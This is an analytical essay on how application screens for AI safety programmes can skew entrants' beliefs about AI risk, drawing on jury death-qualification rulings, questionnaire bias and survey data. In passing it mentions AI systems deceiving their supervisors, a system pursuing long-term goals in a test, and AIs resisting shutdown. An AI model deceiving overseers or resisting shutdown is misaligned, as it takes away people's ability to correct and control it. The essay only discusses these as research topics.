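In the California experiment, people who passed the screen voted guilty at a rate 25 percentage points higher than those who failed. The screen skewed the overall result much less. On the first ballot, 217 of the 288 participants (75.3%) voted guilty, and excluding the 30 opponents raises this to 77.9%. The skew is only 2.6 percentage points because nine in ten people passed.

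The same correlation would produce a much larger skew in a selective fellowship. In the experiment, the correlation between passing the screen and voting guilty was about 0.17, which produced a shift of 0.06 standard deviations. If a fellowship admitted 5% of its applicants, and admission had the same correlation with applicants' risk estimates, the shift would be about 0.76 standard deviations. In the illustrative pool with σ = 1.5, that would raise a median estimate of 5% to about 14%.

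Even a small skew in who serves on a jury can matter, because a single juror can prevent a unanimous verdict. Surveys before 1986 suggested that 11% to 17% of potential jurors could judge guilt fairly but would never vote for death. Death qualification excludes these people. If courts instead drew twelve people at random from everyone able to judge guilt fairly, between 75% and 89% of juries would include at least one of them.

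*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) describes a study of 225 real trials in which the majority on the first ballot got its preferred verdict more than 90% of the time. A screen that changes a few first votes can therefore change some verdicts, but only in cases that would otherwise have been close.

Cowan and colleagues also tested whether excluding people affects how well the rest think. They compared nine juries of only death-qualified jurors with ten that included two to four opponents. Members of the mixed juries correctly answered an average of 9.2 of 14 questions about the evidence, compared with 8.5 in the other juries. They were also more critical of some of the witnesses and less satisfied that their jury had been fair.

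The opponents did not have significantly better memories than anyone else. The difference remained when Cowan and colleagues compared only the death-qualified members of the two kinds of jury, so people seem to have remembered more because they had argued with someone who disagreed. The improvement was modest, at less than one question in 14, and mixed juries did no better on the judge's instructions. Still, the result is direct evidence that a screen of this kind can reduce how much a group's members remember, as well as the group's balance. A research seminar in which nobody doubts the main premise might likewise examine that premise less carefully.

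### Why the Supreme Court allowed the practice

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question of guilt in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). Ardia McCree stood trial in Arkansas for killing a shop owner during a robbery. The judge dismissed eight prospective jurors who said they could never vote for the death penalty. The jury convicted McCree but chose life imprisonment over the death penalty. McCree argued that screening out those jurors had made a conviction more likely, and two lower courts agreed.

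Six of the nine justices ruled against McCree. Justice Rehnquist, who wrote the main opinion, first criticised the research. McCree had submitted fifteen studies, but only six were designed to measure the effect on verdicts, and the Court had already found three of those inadequate in 1968. The participants in the three newer studies were not jurors deciding a real person's fate, and none of the studies could predict how often an excluded juror would have changed a verdict.

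Rehnquist's most important objection was that most of the studies included "nullifiers", people whose opposition to the death penalty would stop them from judging guilt fairly. McCree accepted that courts could exclude nullifiers, but only Cowan and colleagues had removed them from the comparison. In their study, about 37% of the people who would never vote for death were nullifiers. Including them can exaggerate the effect of excluding people who would have judged guilt fairly. Critics of an AI safety screen could make the same mistake by counting every rejected sceptic as a loss, including those who would have refused to do the work.

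After making these criticisms, Rehnquist assumed for the sake of argument that the studies were sound and that death qualification does produce juries "somewhat more 'conviction-prone'". He concluded that the Constitution permits it anyway. The ruling therefore depended on how the law defines a fair jury, not on a finding that the screen was neutral.

McCree had claimed a right to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. Rehnquist replied that this right applies to the pool of potential jurors and does not require the twelve jurors to mirror the community. He added that even if it did, people who share an attitude that would prevent them from doing part of a juror's job are not a protected group in the way that women or Black Americans are.

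McCree also argued that his jury was not impartial. Rehnquist held that a jury is impartial if each member will conscientiously apply the law and find the facts, and McCree conceded that every member of his jury met this standard. Nobody would have objected if the same twelve people had been chosen by chance, so Rehnquist could not see how choosing them under a rule made the jury partial. He also argued that if juries had to contain a balance of opinions, judges would have to balance them by political party and age too.

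Arkansas also had a practical reason for the rule. It wanted one jury to decide both guilt and punishment, because much of the evidence bears on both and a second jury would have to hear it again. A single jury might also help some defendants, since jurors with lingering doubts about guilt might be reluctant to impose death.

Justice Marshall, writing for the three dissenters, answered that McCree objected to the procedure, not to any individual juror. In 1968, Illinois could also have assembled the same jury by chance, yet the Court still overturned the death sentence. Marshall also pointed out that courts could protect both interests by using one jury to decide guilt and another to decide punishment. The extra cost would be modest, because few criminal cases are capital cases and fewer still reach the second stage.

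Marshall had the stronger statistical argument, because a selection procedure can be skewed across many cases even if no individual result looks unusual. Rehnquist's argument is stronger as a point about duties, since a rule that requires only that each juror can do the job is much easier to apply than one that requires a balanced group.

Marshall also raised the problem that asking the questions may change people's minds. In an experiment by Craig Haney, people who watched the questioning about the death penalty became more likely to think the defendant guilty. Long discussions of punishment before a trial may suggest that the court expects a conviction. Applicants who spend half an hour of an interview discussing AI catastrophe could similarly infer what the organisation believes, and those who get in may adjust their views to match.

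The other problem was that people who pass one screen can still be rejected at a later one for views they revealed in the first. Lawyers on each side can dismiss a limited number of jurors without giving a reason. Marshall cited a five-year study of a Florida court circuit in which prosecutors had systematically used these dismissals against people who had expressed opposition to the death penalty, but not enough for the judge to exclude them. Similarly, an AI safety organisation might pass a sceptic at the application stage for a thoughtful answer, and a later interviewer might read that answer and reject the sceptic for the view in it.

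### Jury research since the ruling

Later research has mostly supported the dissenters on the facts. The Jury Expert (2008), a publication about jury trials, reported that death-qualified jurors were more likely to convict capital defendants and to sentence them to death. *Death Qualification in Black and White* (Lynch and Haney, 2018) pointed out that asking prospective jurors whether they would be willing to impose the death penalty can also change a jury's racial make-up, because Black Americans support it much less than white Americans do.

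The Death Penalty Information Center's *Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries* (2026), which is critical of the practice, describes a study of 11 capital jury selections in Wake County, North Carolina. Death qualification removed 27% of Black prospective jurors and 12% of white ones. In 12 trials in Duval County, Florida, it removed over 40% of Black women and 16% of white men. These differences arose without judges having to ask about race, and a screen for attitudes to AI risk could likewise change the mix of disciplines, nationalities or political views among entrants if those are linked to the attitudes it tests.

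The size of the skew can also change while the rule stays the same. The Death Penalty Information Center describes a later California study in which researchers found that death qualification excluded a far higher percentage of people than before. They also called it an "even less predictable prosecution tool", because many death penalty supporters now have serious doubts about the punishment. Selection had become stricter, but the correlation between passing and favouring the prosecution had probably fallen. These changes have opposite effects in the formula for skew, so nobody can infer its present size from experiments from the 1980s. The same would apply to a screen designed when few people had heard of AI risk.

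The legal rule has not changed. In December 2025, the Florida Supreme Court rejected a challenge based on the Duval County figures. It found that the prisoner had raised the claim too late and repeated that only the jury pool has to represent the community. In *Towards Death Disqualification*, Nahoum (2026) urges the courts to abandon the rule, partly because public support for the death penalty has fallen from about 70% in 1986 to 52%.

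### Questionnaires about revising beliefs

Death qualification favours one side even when everyone understands the question the same way. Questionnaires can also favour one side because people understand the questions differently. In *The Need for Intellectual Diversity in Psychological Science* (2019), Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak reported finding this problem in their own scale of actively open-minded thinking.

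The scale asks people how far they agree with general statements about thinking. Several are about changing one's beliefs, such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." People who agree score as more open-minded. Researchers had found that religious people scored markedly lower, which seemed to show that they were less willing to follow evidence.

Stanovich and Toplak came to suspect that religious and secular people read the word "beliefs" differently. A religious person may take it to mean faith in God, which is central to their life and may not seem to them like a hypothesis to test. A secular person is more likely to think of an ordinary opinion, perhaps about diet or the economy, that they could easily give up. Religious people therefore have to make a much larger concession to get the same score on the statement. When Stanovich and Toplak compared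 the belief-revision items with differently worded ones, they found that the belief-revision items had inflated the negative correlation with religious belief.

They thought the mistake happened because the research group that wrote the scale was largely secular, and nobody in it had noticed how a religious person would read the items. Kahan found that people judge a test of open-mindedness by who does well on it, which suggests why such a mistake can last. Low scores for religious people would not have surprised most secular psychologists, so they had little reason to look for a fault in the wording.

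The effect on a selected group could be large. Suppose a programme admitted the top 10% of applicants on a questionnaire whose scores correlated at −0.5 with religious belief. On average, entrants would be 0.88 standard deviations less religious than applicants overall. If better wording weakened the correlation to −0.2, the difference would fall to 0.35. These correlations are hypothetical, but they show that a few badly worded items could account for more than half of a skew. The rest might reflect a real difference in how the groups think, or a fault that nobody had yet found.

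An AI safety programme could easily write an item with the same flaw. "I take surprising conclusions seriously even when most people dismiss them" sounds like it is about open-mindedness. But a believer in AI risk will probably think of AI risk, and can agree by describing what they already do. A sceptic who also thinks of AI risk has to endorse a habit that they think has led other people astray. The statement "I would give up a view I care about if the evidence went against it" might instead be harder for a believer to agree with than for a sceptic who had never cared much about AI.

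### Theism among philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion spend their careers on arguments about whether God exists, and most of them believe that God does. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, reported in David Bourget and David Chalmers's *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), 14.6% of the philosophers in the main sample accepted or leaned towards theism and 72.8% towards atheism. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, about 72% accepted or leaned towards theism.

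That figure could mean that the arguments convince the people who know them best, or that theists are more likely to specialise in the subject. If persuasion alone produced it, starting from a group as sceptical as philosophers in general, the arguments would have had to convert about two-thirds of the non-theists who took up the subject. If nobody ever changed their mind, theists would have to be about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in it. That ratio is large but easy to believe, since a philosopher who thinks there is no God has an obvious reason to work on something else.

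Accounts that philosophers of religion give of their careers also point towards selection. For *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018), Helen De Cruz asked them about their backgrounds and motives. Some said they entered the field because they already had a faith that they wanted to understand better or defend. De Cruz concluded that upbringing and education influence the views of philosophers of religion.

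Such accounts depend on memory and on who chose to answer, and they do not rule out persuasion. Some people gain or lose faith while studying the arguments. A firmer answer would need a record of graduate students' beliefs before they chose a specialism and again some years later. On their own, the survey figures, like the high risk estimates of AI safety researchers, are weak evidence that studying the arguments persuades people.

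### Where each skew comes from

Rewording a questionnaire can reduce its skew without changing what it is meant to measure. Clearer questions would not reduce the skew from death qualification, because willingness to impose the death penalty is linked to how people judge evidence of guilt. Courts would have to change whom they exclude, or limit the exclusion to the decision about punishment.

The theist majority in the philosophy of religion could have arisen without any admissions panel favouring theists. If a graduate programme chose its students by lottery, most of them would probably still be theists, because most of the applicants would be.

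## When a skew is a fault and when it is not

A biology department that tests applicants on their reasoning and knowledge of the evidence will admit few creationists. Its entrants will accept evolution more often than its applicants do, but hardly anyone would call the test biased. People who find AI risk arguments convincing can defend an openness screen in the same way. If the arguments are sound, good reasoners will tend to accept them, so any accurate test of reasoning will select entrants with higher risk estimates, on average, than the applicants.

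Selecting for reasoning ability could noticeably raise the admitted group's risk estimates. Suppose ability correlates at 0.2 with risk estimates because good reasoners can see that the arguments work, and test marks correlate at 0.8 with ability. The top 10% of scorers would then have a median estimate of about 7%, compared with 5% in the whole illustrative pool (σ = 1.5).

This objection shows that a skew alone doesn't prove bias. But it assumes the arguments are sound, and well-informed people disagree about that. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. When experts differ this much, an applicant's estimate is weak evidence of how well they reason.

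The objection also justifies only screens that test reasoning. An interviewer who rewards people for taking AI risk seriously will pass some who accept the arguments for bad reasons. An organisation that relies on the objection must also accept the opposite result. If sceptics did better on its reasoning test, the people it admitted would be less worried about AI risk than its applicants, and it would have no grounds for changing the test.

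### Two standards of neutrality

A screen achieves *equal means* if entrants' average risk estimate matches the applicant pool's. It gives *equal treatment* if, among people of equal ability, those with high and low estimates pass at the same rate. Ability here means whatever the programme has good reason to select for.

Suppose 100 of 200 applicants put the risk at 30% and the other 100 at 5%, and strong reasoners are somewhat more common in the first group. In Screen A, assessors mark only reasoning. In Screen B, they use the same test but adjust the pass mark for strong reasoners until both groups get the same number of places.

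| Applicants | Number | Pass screen A | Pass screen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reasoners, estimate 30% | 60 | 30 (50%) | 26 (43%) |
| Strong reasoners, estimate 5% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 24 (60%) |
| Weaker reasoners, estimate 30% | 40 | 4 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Weaker reasoners, estimate 5% | 60 | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Average estimate | 17.5% | 19.2% | 17.5% |

Screen A applies the same standard regardless of people's risk estimates, but it does not produce equal mean estimates. Screen B does, by holding strong reasoners with high estimates to a tougher standard than strong reasoners with low ones.

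A screen can also favour believers when the averages are equal. If the two estimates in the table are swapped, so that strong reasoners are more often doubters, Screen B passes 60% of the strong reasoners who believe the arguments and 43% of those who doubt them, yet the entrants' average is still 17.5%. An organisation that compared only the averages would conclude that its screen was neutral.

Equal treatment is therefore the better test of bias, because it shows whether equally able applicants have different chances depending on their conclusions. A difference in means may only reflect a link between ability and belief that existed before anyone applied.

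The standard works only if ability is defined well. If an organisation counts finding the arguments compelling as an ability, even a screen for endorsement will count as equal treatment. Willingness to engage is a harder case, because a programme may need it and it may be more common among believers. A screen that passes equally willing people at equal rates would then be fair but still cause a skew towards believers. Whether the programme should accept that skew depends on how much willingness the work requires. Someone who will spend two years studying how AI systems might deceive their supervisors needs more of it than someone who will maintain the computers.

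Errors in measuring ability can also make a fair screen look biased. Suppose a separate test sorts the applicants in the table into strong and weaker reasoners but misclassifies one in five of each. Among those labeled strong, screen A would pass about 44% of people with high estimates and 39% of people with low ones, because a larger share of the low-estimate people with that label are really weaker reasoners.

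### What agreement among engaged people shows

Believers often argue that good reasoners accept the arguments for AI risk, since most people who have studied them in depth do. Sempere, whose 2023 essay recommended Trammell's account of how doubters drop out, thinks this proves much less than it seems to. Sempere argued that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time developing arguments for AI risk, while no community had put equal effort into arguments against it.

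Sempere quoted a discussion among fellow members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group. One member thought that people who dismiss the risk at once would probably give weak reasons if asked, and that believers would have good replies. But if the dismissers had to spend years on the question, their case might become much more competitive. The best case for doubt may therefore never be developed.

A reader of the essay illustrated this with invented numbers. Each sceptic brings 20 points of evidence and loses to a community that has collected 50. Together, the sceptics might have had 100, but nobody combines their evidence.

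The Samotsvety member worried most about losing people with relevant knowledge, such as neuroscientists, policy specialists and machine-learning engineers who thought progress in the field was slow. AI has since advanced much faster than such engineers expected, so the people who leave may be wrong too. But if they had stayed, they might have stated their predictions clearly enough for everyone to learn from how those predictions turned out.

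Nobody in the quoted discussion took the imbalance to show that the risk is small. The same member compared AI risk with Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, but also with evolution, whose supporters had compiled long lists of replies to creationists and were right. The imbalance undermines the inference that my side is right because it wins the arguments I have seen. The member thought it would be more informative to know whether people move towards one side as they learn more, and which side's supporters seem more able. Sempere's own estimate was about 10%, and the essay was aimed at people who put the chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes at 70% or more.

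The fullest reply in the comments came from a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The staff member thought selection was real but minor, because it affects every widespread claim. People probably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but they can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. The staff member argued that after decades of debate, selection usually means only that a reader has to search a little longer for the main arguments on each side. An imbalance of effort also matters less when people are looking for their thousandth argument than for their tenth.

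The staff member added that selection also works in the other direction. Machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on catastrophic risk, and many have financial and social reasons to say that their work is safe.

Sempere replied that MIRI employed someone to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" employed anyone to argue the opposite. The MIRI staff member had published a list of reasons to worry less, which is some evidence against one-sidedness. But Sempere's argument didn't depend on anyone being dishonest. Medieval theologians produced many proofs of God without conspiring, because the people who wrote about the subject believed in God.

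The MIRI staff member also conceded that the effort spent on opposing arguments had been shallower and had mostly gone into the kind used in casual conversation or newspaper columns. This seems to weaken the reply considerably, because Sempere's complaint was that nobody had developed the case for doubt in depth, and a longer search cannot find an argument that nobody has worked out.

Another commenter, who worked for a careers advice organisation, pointed out that many people have already allowed for selection. They find the arguments persuasive and reach a fairly high probability, then lower it because they distrust how the arguments reached them. The commenter had arrived at about 5% this way, so discounting it again would partly count the same problem twice. Someone else replied that 5% might be the number people give when they cannot rule something out. With this much uncertainty, one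 would expect some thoughtful people to give 0.1% or 0.001%, but they rarely do.

Since 2023, critics have done more of the work that Sempere found missing. Barnett and his co-authors published a long rebuttal, and the Forecasting Research Institute paid sceptics to study the question for a median of 80 hours each. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered philosophers who had criticised their paper on how humanity might survive advanced AI. One critic had argued that humanity could survive extremely powerful AI by successfully giving it human values. The three replied with several challenges, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours.

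Readers can now judge more of the criticism on its merits, as Raemon did, so Sempere's argument is weaker than it was in 2023. But 80 hours is still very little compared with a career. A screen designer should therefore not treat agreement among engaged people as proof that belief in AI risk shows good reasoning.

### What a skew costs even if the conclusion is true

People can reach a true conclusion through bad arguments, and a group that already accepts the conclusion has little reason to check them. Another commenter on Sempere's essay gave a possible example. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, which shows at most that a very intelligent system could have harmful goals. The commenter guessed that between 20% and 80% of people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, thought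 the thesis showed that harmful goals were extremely likely. A sceptic would have had a strong motive to notice this mistake. A research group that makes it could spend years on the wrong problem, even if AI is dangerous.

Including a few sceptics helps only if they voice their doubts. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes policy and legal discussions in which people who raised doubts about AI's capabilities first apologised for sounding like sceptics and insisted that they weren't. The apology seemed to make the others trust them more. Salvaggio's low opinion of AI's abilities has held up poorly, but this observation doesn't depend on it. If this behaviour is typical, a programme with five sceptics in a cohort of 120 may get even less criticism than you would expect from five sceptics.

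A skew can also affect forecasts on other subjects. At r = 0.3, the entrants chosen from the illustrative pool have risk estimates about 0.53 standard deviations above the pool's average. Suppose that risk estimates correlate at 0.5 with forecasts of the number of serious AI accidents next year, and that the screen affects those forecasts in no other way. The entrants' forecasts would then average about 0.26 standard deviations above the pool's. If their individual errors were independent, averaging 120 people's forecasts would leave a random error of about 0.09 standard deviations. The shift from the screen would be almost three times as large, and admitting more people in the same way would not reduce it.

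Such a shift makes forecasts worse only if the pool's average was about right or already too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a shift towards the more concerned experts would have improved superforecasters' predictions of AI progress, but probably not their predictions overall. Concerned people could be right about the long-term risk and still be wrong about what will happen next year.

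Outsiders may also mistake a skewed group's views for independent expert opinion. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The survey supports that conclusion only if researchers' views did not affect whether they were in the sample.

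Independence also matters when people compare two figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Nolan notes that machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a similar figure, 10%, in response to a question about humanity losing control of advanced AI. The second figure lends some support to the first because AI Impacts surveyed researchers in general. It would lend much less if it came from a group like the attendees of the 2026 summit, whom the organisers had invited for their work on such risks. Likewise, if three safety organisations all hire from the same fellowship and their staff all give a median of 10%, a journalist may count three confirmations even though all the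 staff passed through the same screen.

People may also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. The MIRI employee who ran an older survey of people in the field wondered, in a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, whether respondents had given higher estimates because they knew the survey's author thought the risk was high.

Suspicion of this kind can also damage accurate surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses AI Impacts' work alongside effective altruism's focus on AI, and reports critics' complaint that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. If safety organisations select people for their conclusions, critics have an easy reason to dismiss whatever those people report, even when it is true.

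### Selection in the opposite direction

People who think AI could kill everyone have a reason to avoid the companies that build it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. According to Nolan, Coxon said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged researchers at those companies to leave.

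Working in AI can also lower people's estimates of the risk without anyone leaving the field. Bengio admits that he minimised colleagues' warnings for a long time because it was too painful to believe that his life's work could do harm.

Resignations probably change a workforce's average less than people's decisions not to join. Suppose that a company's staff have a median risk estimate of 5%, that 5% of them leave in a year, and that the median among those who leave is 16%. The median among those who stay would fall only to about 4.7%. Suppose instead that 1% of all qualified researchers work at such companies, and that the correlation between working there and risk estimates is only −0.05. The average among the companies' staff would then be 0.05 × √99, or about half a standard deviation, below the average among all qualified researchers. If σ = 1.5 and the median among all qualified researchers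 is 5%, the median among the companies' staff would be about 2.4%.

However, some people with high estimates stay at these companies or join them. Besides Hubinger, Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board while warning that people would permanently lose control of superintelligent AI without better ways to align it.

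A high estimate of AI risk can be a reason to join an AI company as well as a reason to leave one. Bengio accepts that insiders have far more information and resources to make a difference. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but believe no rival would act as responsibly. A company that attracts people with this argument could have staff who are more worried than AI researchers in general, while another company's staff are less worried.

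The people quoted above mostly work on safety or oversight, so their statements are weak evidence of the views of engineers who make the models more capable. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development, so concern is not confined to a few people. But the letter doesn't establish the average view, because nobody knows what the employees who didn't sign think. To measure the skew, a researcher would need risk estimates from these companies' staff and from similarly qualified people who turned the companies down or never applied.

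Without such figures, industry engineers' lack of concern is weak evidence that the risk is low, because engineers who were very concerned would have been less likely to work in industry. This weakens an argument from a commenter on Sempere's essay, who said that Google's engineers probably understand AI software much better than most safety researchers do, and that it should count for a lot that so many of them are unconcerned. Sempere pointed out another difficulty. People in industry have often already heard the safety community's arguments, so it is hard to find out what they would have concluded from their work alone.

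A safety programme could defend its skew as a useful counterweight to the companies' skew, but the two balance only in a survey that combines both groups. In the two illustrations, the programme's entrants have a median of 10% and the companies' staff have a median of 2.4%, so a survey that sampled both groups equally would give about 5%. The fellows would still spend their seminars mostly with people more worried than the applicants were, and the companies' engineers would still make their daily decisions among people less worried than other researchers.

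## Which criteria reduce the skew

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a fellowship. Six hundred are doubters who put the risk at 2%, 400 are believers who put it at 20%, and the two groups are equally able. An interview passes 10% of the doubters and 25% of the believers, so 60 doubters and 100 believers get in. The entrants' average estimate is 13.3%, compared with 9.2% in the pool, and differences in ability cannot explain the increase.

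The organisation can change its questions so that marks depend less on what applicants believe, or it can keep the questions and change the procedure around them. Changing the questions is usually the better place to start, because a procedure that only corrects how many believers and doubters pass doesn't change how interviewers judge them. Interviewers will still pass closed-minded believers, and they will fill the doubters' places with whichever doubters sound most like believers.

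### Testing skill and asking nothing about risk

A coding test, a work sample or a research record measures whether someone can do the job. Selecting on these causes no skew if the marks are unrelated to applicants' risk estimates. A work sample can also make up for a lack of experience in the field. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by an applicant who won a place for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on their CV and a poor coding test score. They thought an essay proposing a research project was the main reason they got an interview.

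References can still make a skill screen favour applicants who agree that AI risk is serious. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 250 applicants for summer 2026, 11% of the pool, had a referee at an AI safety organisation. Research streams ranked 19.6% of them, compared with 7.2% of everyone else, so they made up 26% of the people ranked. Part of the gap exists because many people who failed the first stage never supplied references, and a referee in the field may also have seen more relevant work. But people who think the risk is small have less reason to have worked for such an organisation. MATS suggests showing this information to reviewers more prominently, which could increase the skew. The screen's designer could instead hide referees' employers and ask every referee the same questions about the applicant's work.

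The choice of skill test can also favour believers. MATS judges its application questions by how well they predict mentors' average ratings of fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. An organisation that kept the tests that best predicted this average would partly be choosing tests that predict agreement. Using only the first two ratings would reduce this bias but not remove it. MATS found that a single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation in the ratings, so a mentor's general impression of a fellow probably affects all four.

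The main drawback of testing only skill is that the organisation learns nothing about candidates' willingness to engage. This matters most for people who will choose their own research problems, so the organisation needs to assess their willingness as well.

### Reasoning about another subject

A topic-neutral task can show how someone reasons without revealing what they think about AI. The *MSFP 2019 participant application*, for a MIRI summer fellowship, included a short probability puzzle and asked applicants to describe their reasoning. A well-known puzzle of this kind has three cards, one red on both sides, one white on both sides, and one with a side of each colour. You draw a card at random and see a red side. The chance that the other side is also red is two-thirds, because two of the three red sides belong to the all-red card.

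Someone who has seen the puzzle before will get it right without reasoning, and people who spend time in AI safety circles may be more likely to have seen it. A longer task on invented material avoids this problem. For summer 2026, many MATS streams used a test in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports results for 393 people. The test and the composite skills score predicted about equally well which of them the streams would rank (AUC 0.634 and 0.624). The two had a correlation of only 0.03, so the test measured something the score missed.

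However, being ranked is not the same as doing good research. The material may also not have been fully neutral. The applicant who wrote about the autumn round describes a fictional AI-related scenario where applicants had to propose hypotheses and decide which to follow up first. A designer could set the same task in a fishery or a hospital.

Cheating is a larger problem. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on the test. They averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Streams ranked only three of the 24, but they could discount only cheating that MATS had detected. A supervised session, or ten minutes of live questions about the written answer, would be safer.

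Questionnaires about open-mindedness are easier to administer, and some evidence supports them. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) asked people to estimate uncertain quantities in three studies. Of the traits the researchers measured, which included grit and enjoyment of thinking, only actively open-minded thinking predicted performance.

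But these questionnaires are better suited to research than to admissions. Applicants have much more to gain from a high score than volunteers in a study do, and few people who want a fellowship will agree that changing your mind is a sign of weakness. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) also cites an analysis which found that no set of items from the 41-item scale could validly rank individuals. Some items have made religious people look more closed-minded than they are, and items about surprising conclusions could do the same to sceptics.

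Brand and colleagues doubt that open-mindedness is a stable trait and expect it to vary with a person's exposure to other views on each subject. If they are right, someone who reasons openly about fisheries may not do so about AI. A topic-neutral task, though a good test of reasoning, is therefore a weak test of openness to AI risk arguments.

### A forecasting record

Assessors can check forecasts against events, so their own opinions need not affect the score. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and lower scores are better.

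Measuring skill this way takes many questions. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen half the time, and that one applicant always says 50% and another always says 60%. The first applicant's expected score is better by only 0.01 per question, while luck moves the difference by about 0.1 on each. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 independent questions. Few applicants have a record that long, and people with the free time to build one are not a random sample.

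Requiring a forecasting record could also skew selection towards people with low risk estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of the risk than AI experts did, and also underestimated AI progress more. Accuracy and risk estimates were not significantly correlated in the tournament, so the difference may come from who becomes a superforecaster rather than from accuracy. A forecasting record is most useful as a criterion for jobs that involve forecasting, and it should cover questions from several fields.

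### Finding flaws on both sides

Applicants could read one argument that the risk is high and another that it is low, and look for flaws in each. This measures whether they can criticise an argument whose conclusion they like, which is closer to openness than what a puzzle measures. Believers and doubters face the same difficulty, since each group has to criticise an argument for its own view.

The task is fair only if the two arguments are equally easy to fault. The marking key matters as much as the texts. Suppose people find 80% of the listed flaws in an argument they reject and 50% in one they accept. If the key lists four flaws in each argument, believers and doubters both find an average of 5.2 of the eight flaws. But if believers wrote the key and listed five flaws in the low-risk argument and three in the high-risk one, believers would find 5.5 on average and doubters 4.9.

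A designer can match the arguments by building the same mistake into both, such as generalising from conditions that may not hold in other cases. The high-risk argument might be that AI systems will pursue long-term goals because one did so in a test, although the testers had told it to. The low-risk argument might be that future systems will accept being shut down because current ones do, although current ones could not prevent it. People from both camps should then try the task, and the designer should replace any flaw that one camp finds obvious and the other disputes.

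The evidence for this task comes mostly from studies of other topics. For example, people rate research on violent video games more highly when they like its conclusion. Writing and piloting the texts might take a few weeks, and a programme would need new texts each year because past applicants would share the old ones. The task suits research programmes, whose fellows will have to criticise work they agree with.

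### Passing as someone who disagrees

In an ideological Turing test, a person argues for a view they reject and tries to pass as someone who holds it. The name refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass as human. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological version on Econlib (2011) after fellow economist Paul Krugman said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested joining a chat room with five liberals who had PhDs in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

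Caplan thought that being able to state an opposing view as well as its supporters do was a sign of objectivity and wisdom. Doubters and believers can both do this without changing their minds, so a test of this ability should distinguish engaging with an argument from agreeing with it better than an interview does.

Brand and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. They asked 600 people in Britain, 100 on each side of three disputes, to give three reasons for their own position and three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation met the absolute standard if real supporters of the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. It met the relative standard if they agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with one another's reasons.

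| Writers and the view they imitated | Passed absolute mark | Passed relative mark |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans imitating non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans imitating vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents imitating supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters imitating opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Brexit supporters imitating opponents | 46% | 64% |
| Brexit opponents imitating supporters | 44% | 66% |

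By the absolute mark, vegans looked far worse than non-vegans at understanding their opponents. But vegans agreed strongly with most arguments for veganism, giving real ones an average of 6.0 out of 7, while non-vegans gave their own side's arguments only 4.5. Once Brand and colleagues allowed for this, the two groups did equally well. An AI safety programme could make the same mistake. If believers on its panel strongly agree with any argument for high risk, while its sceptics are lukewarm about every argument, sceptical candidates will pass more easily than believing ones. The programme needs to set its standard using genuine arguments from both camps.

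People who passed also thought better of their opponents, which suggests that the test captures some open-mindedness. In the dispute over veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute mark rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. But with the relative mark the figures were 58% and 56%, so most of this evidence depends on the absolute mark, which is less fair.

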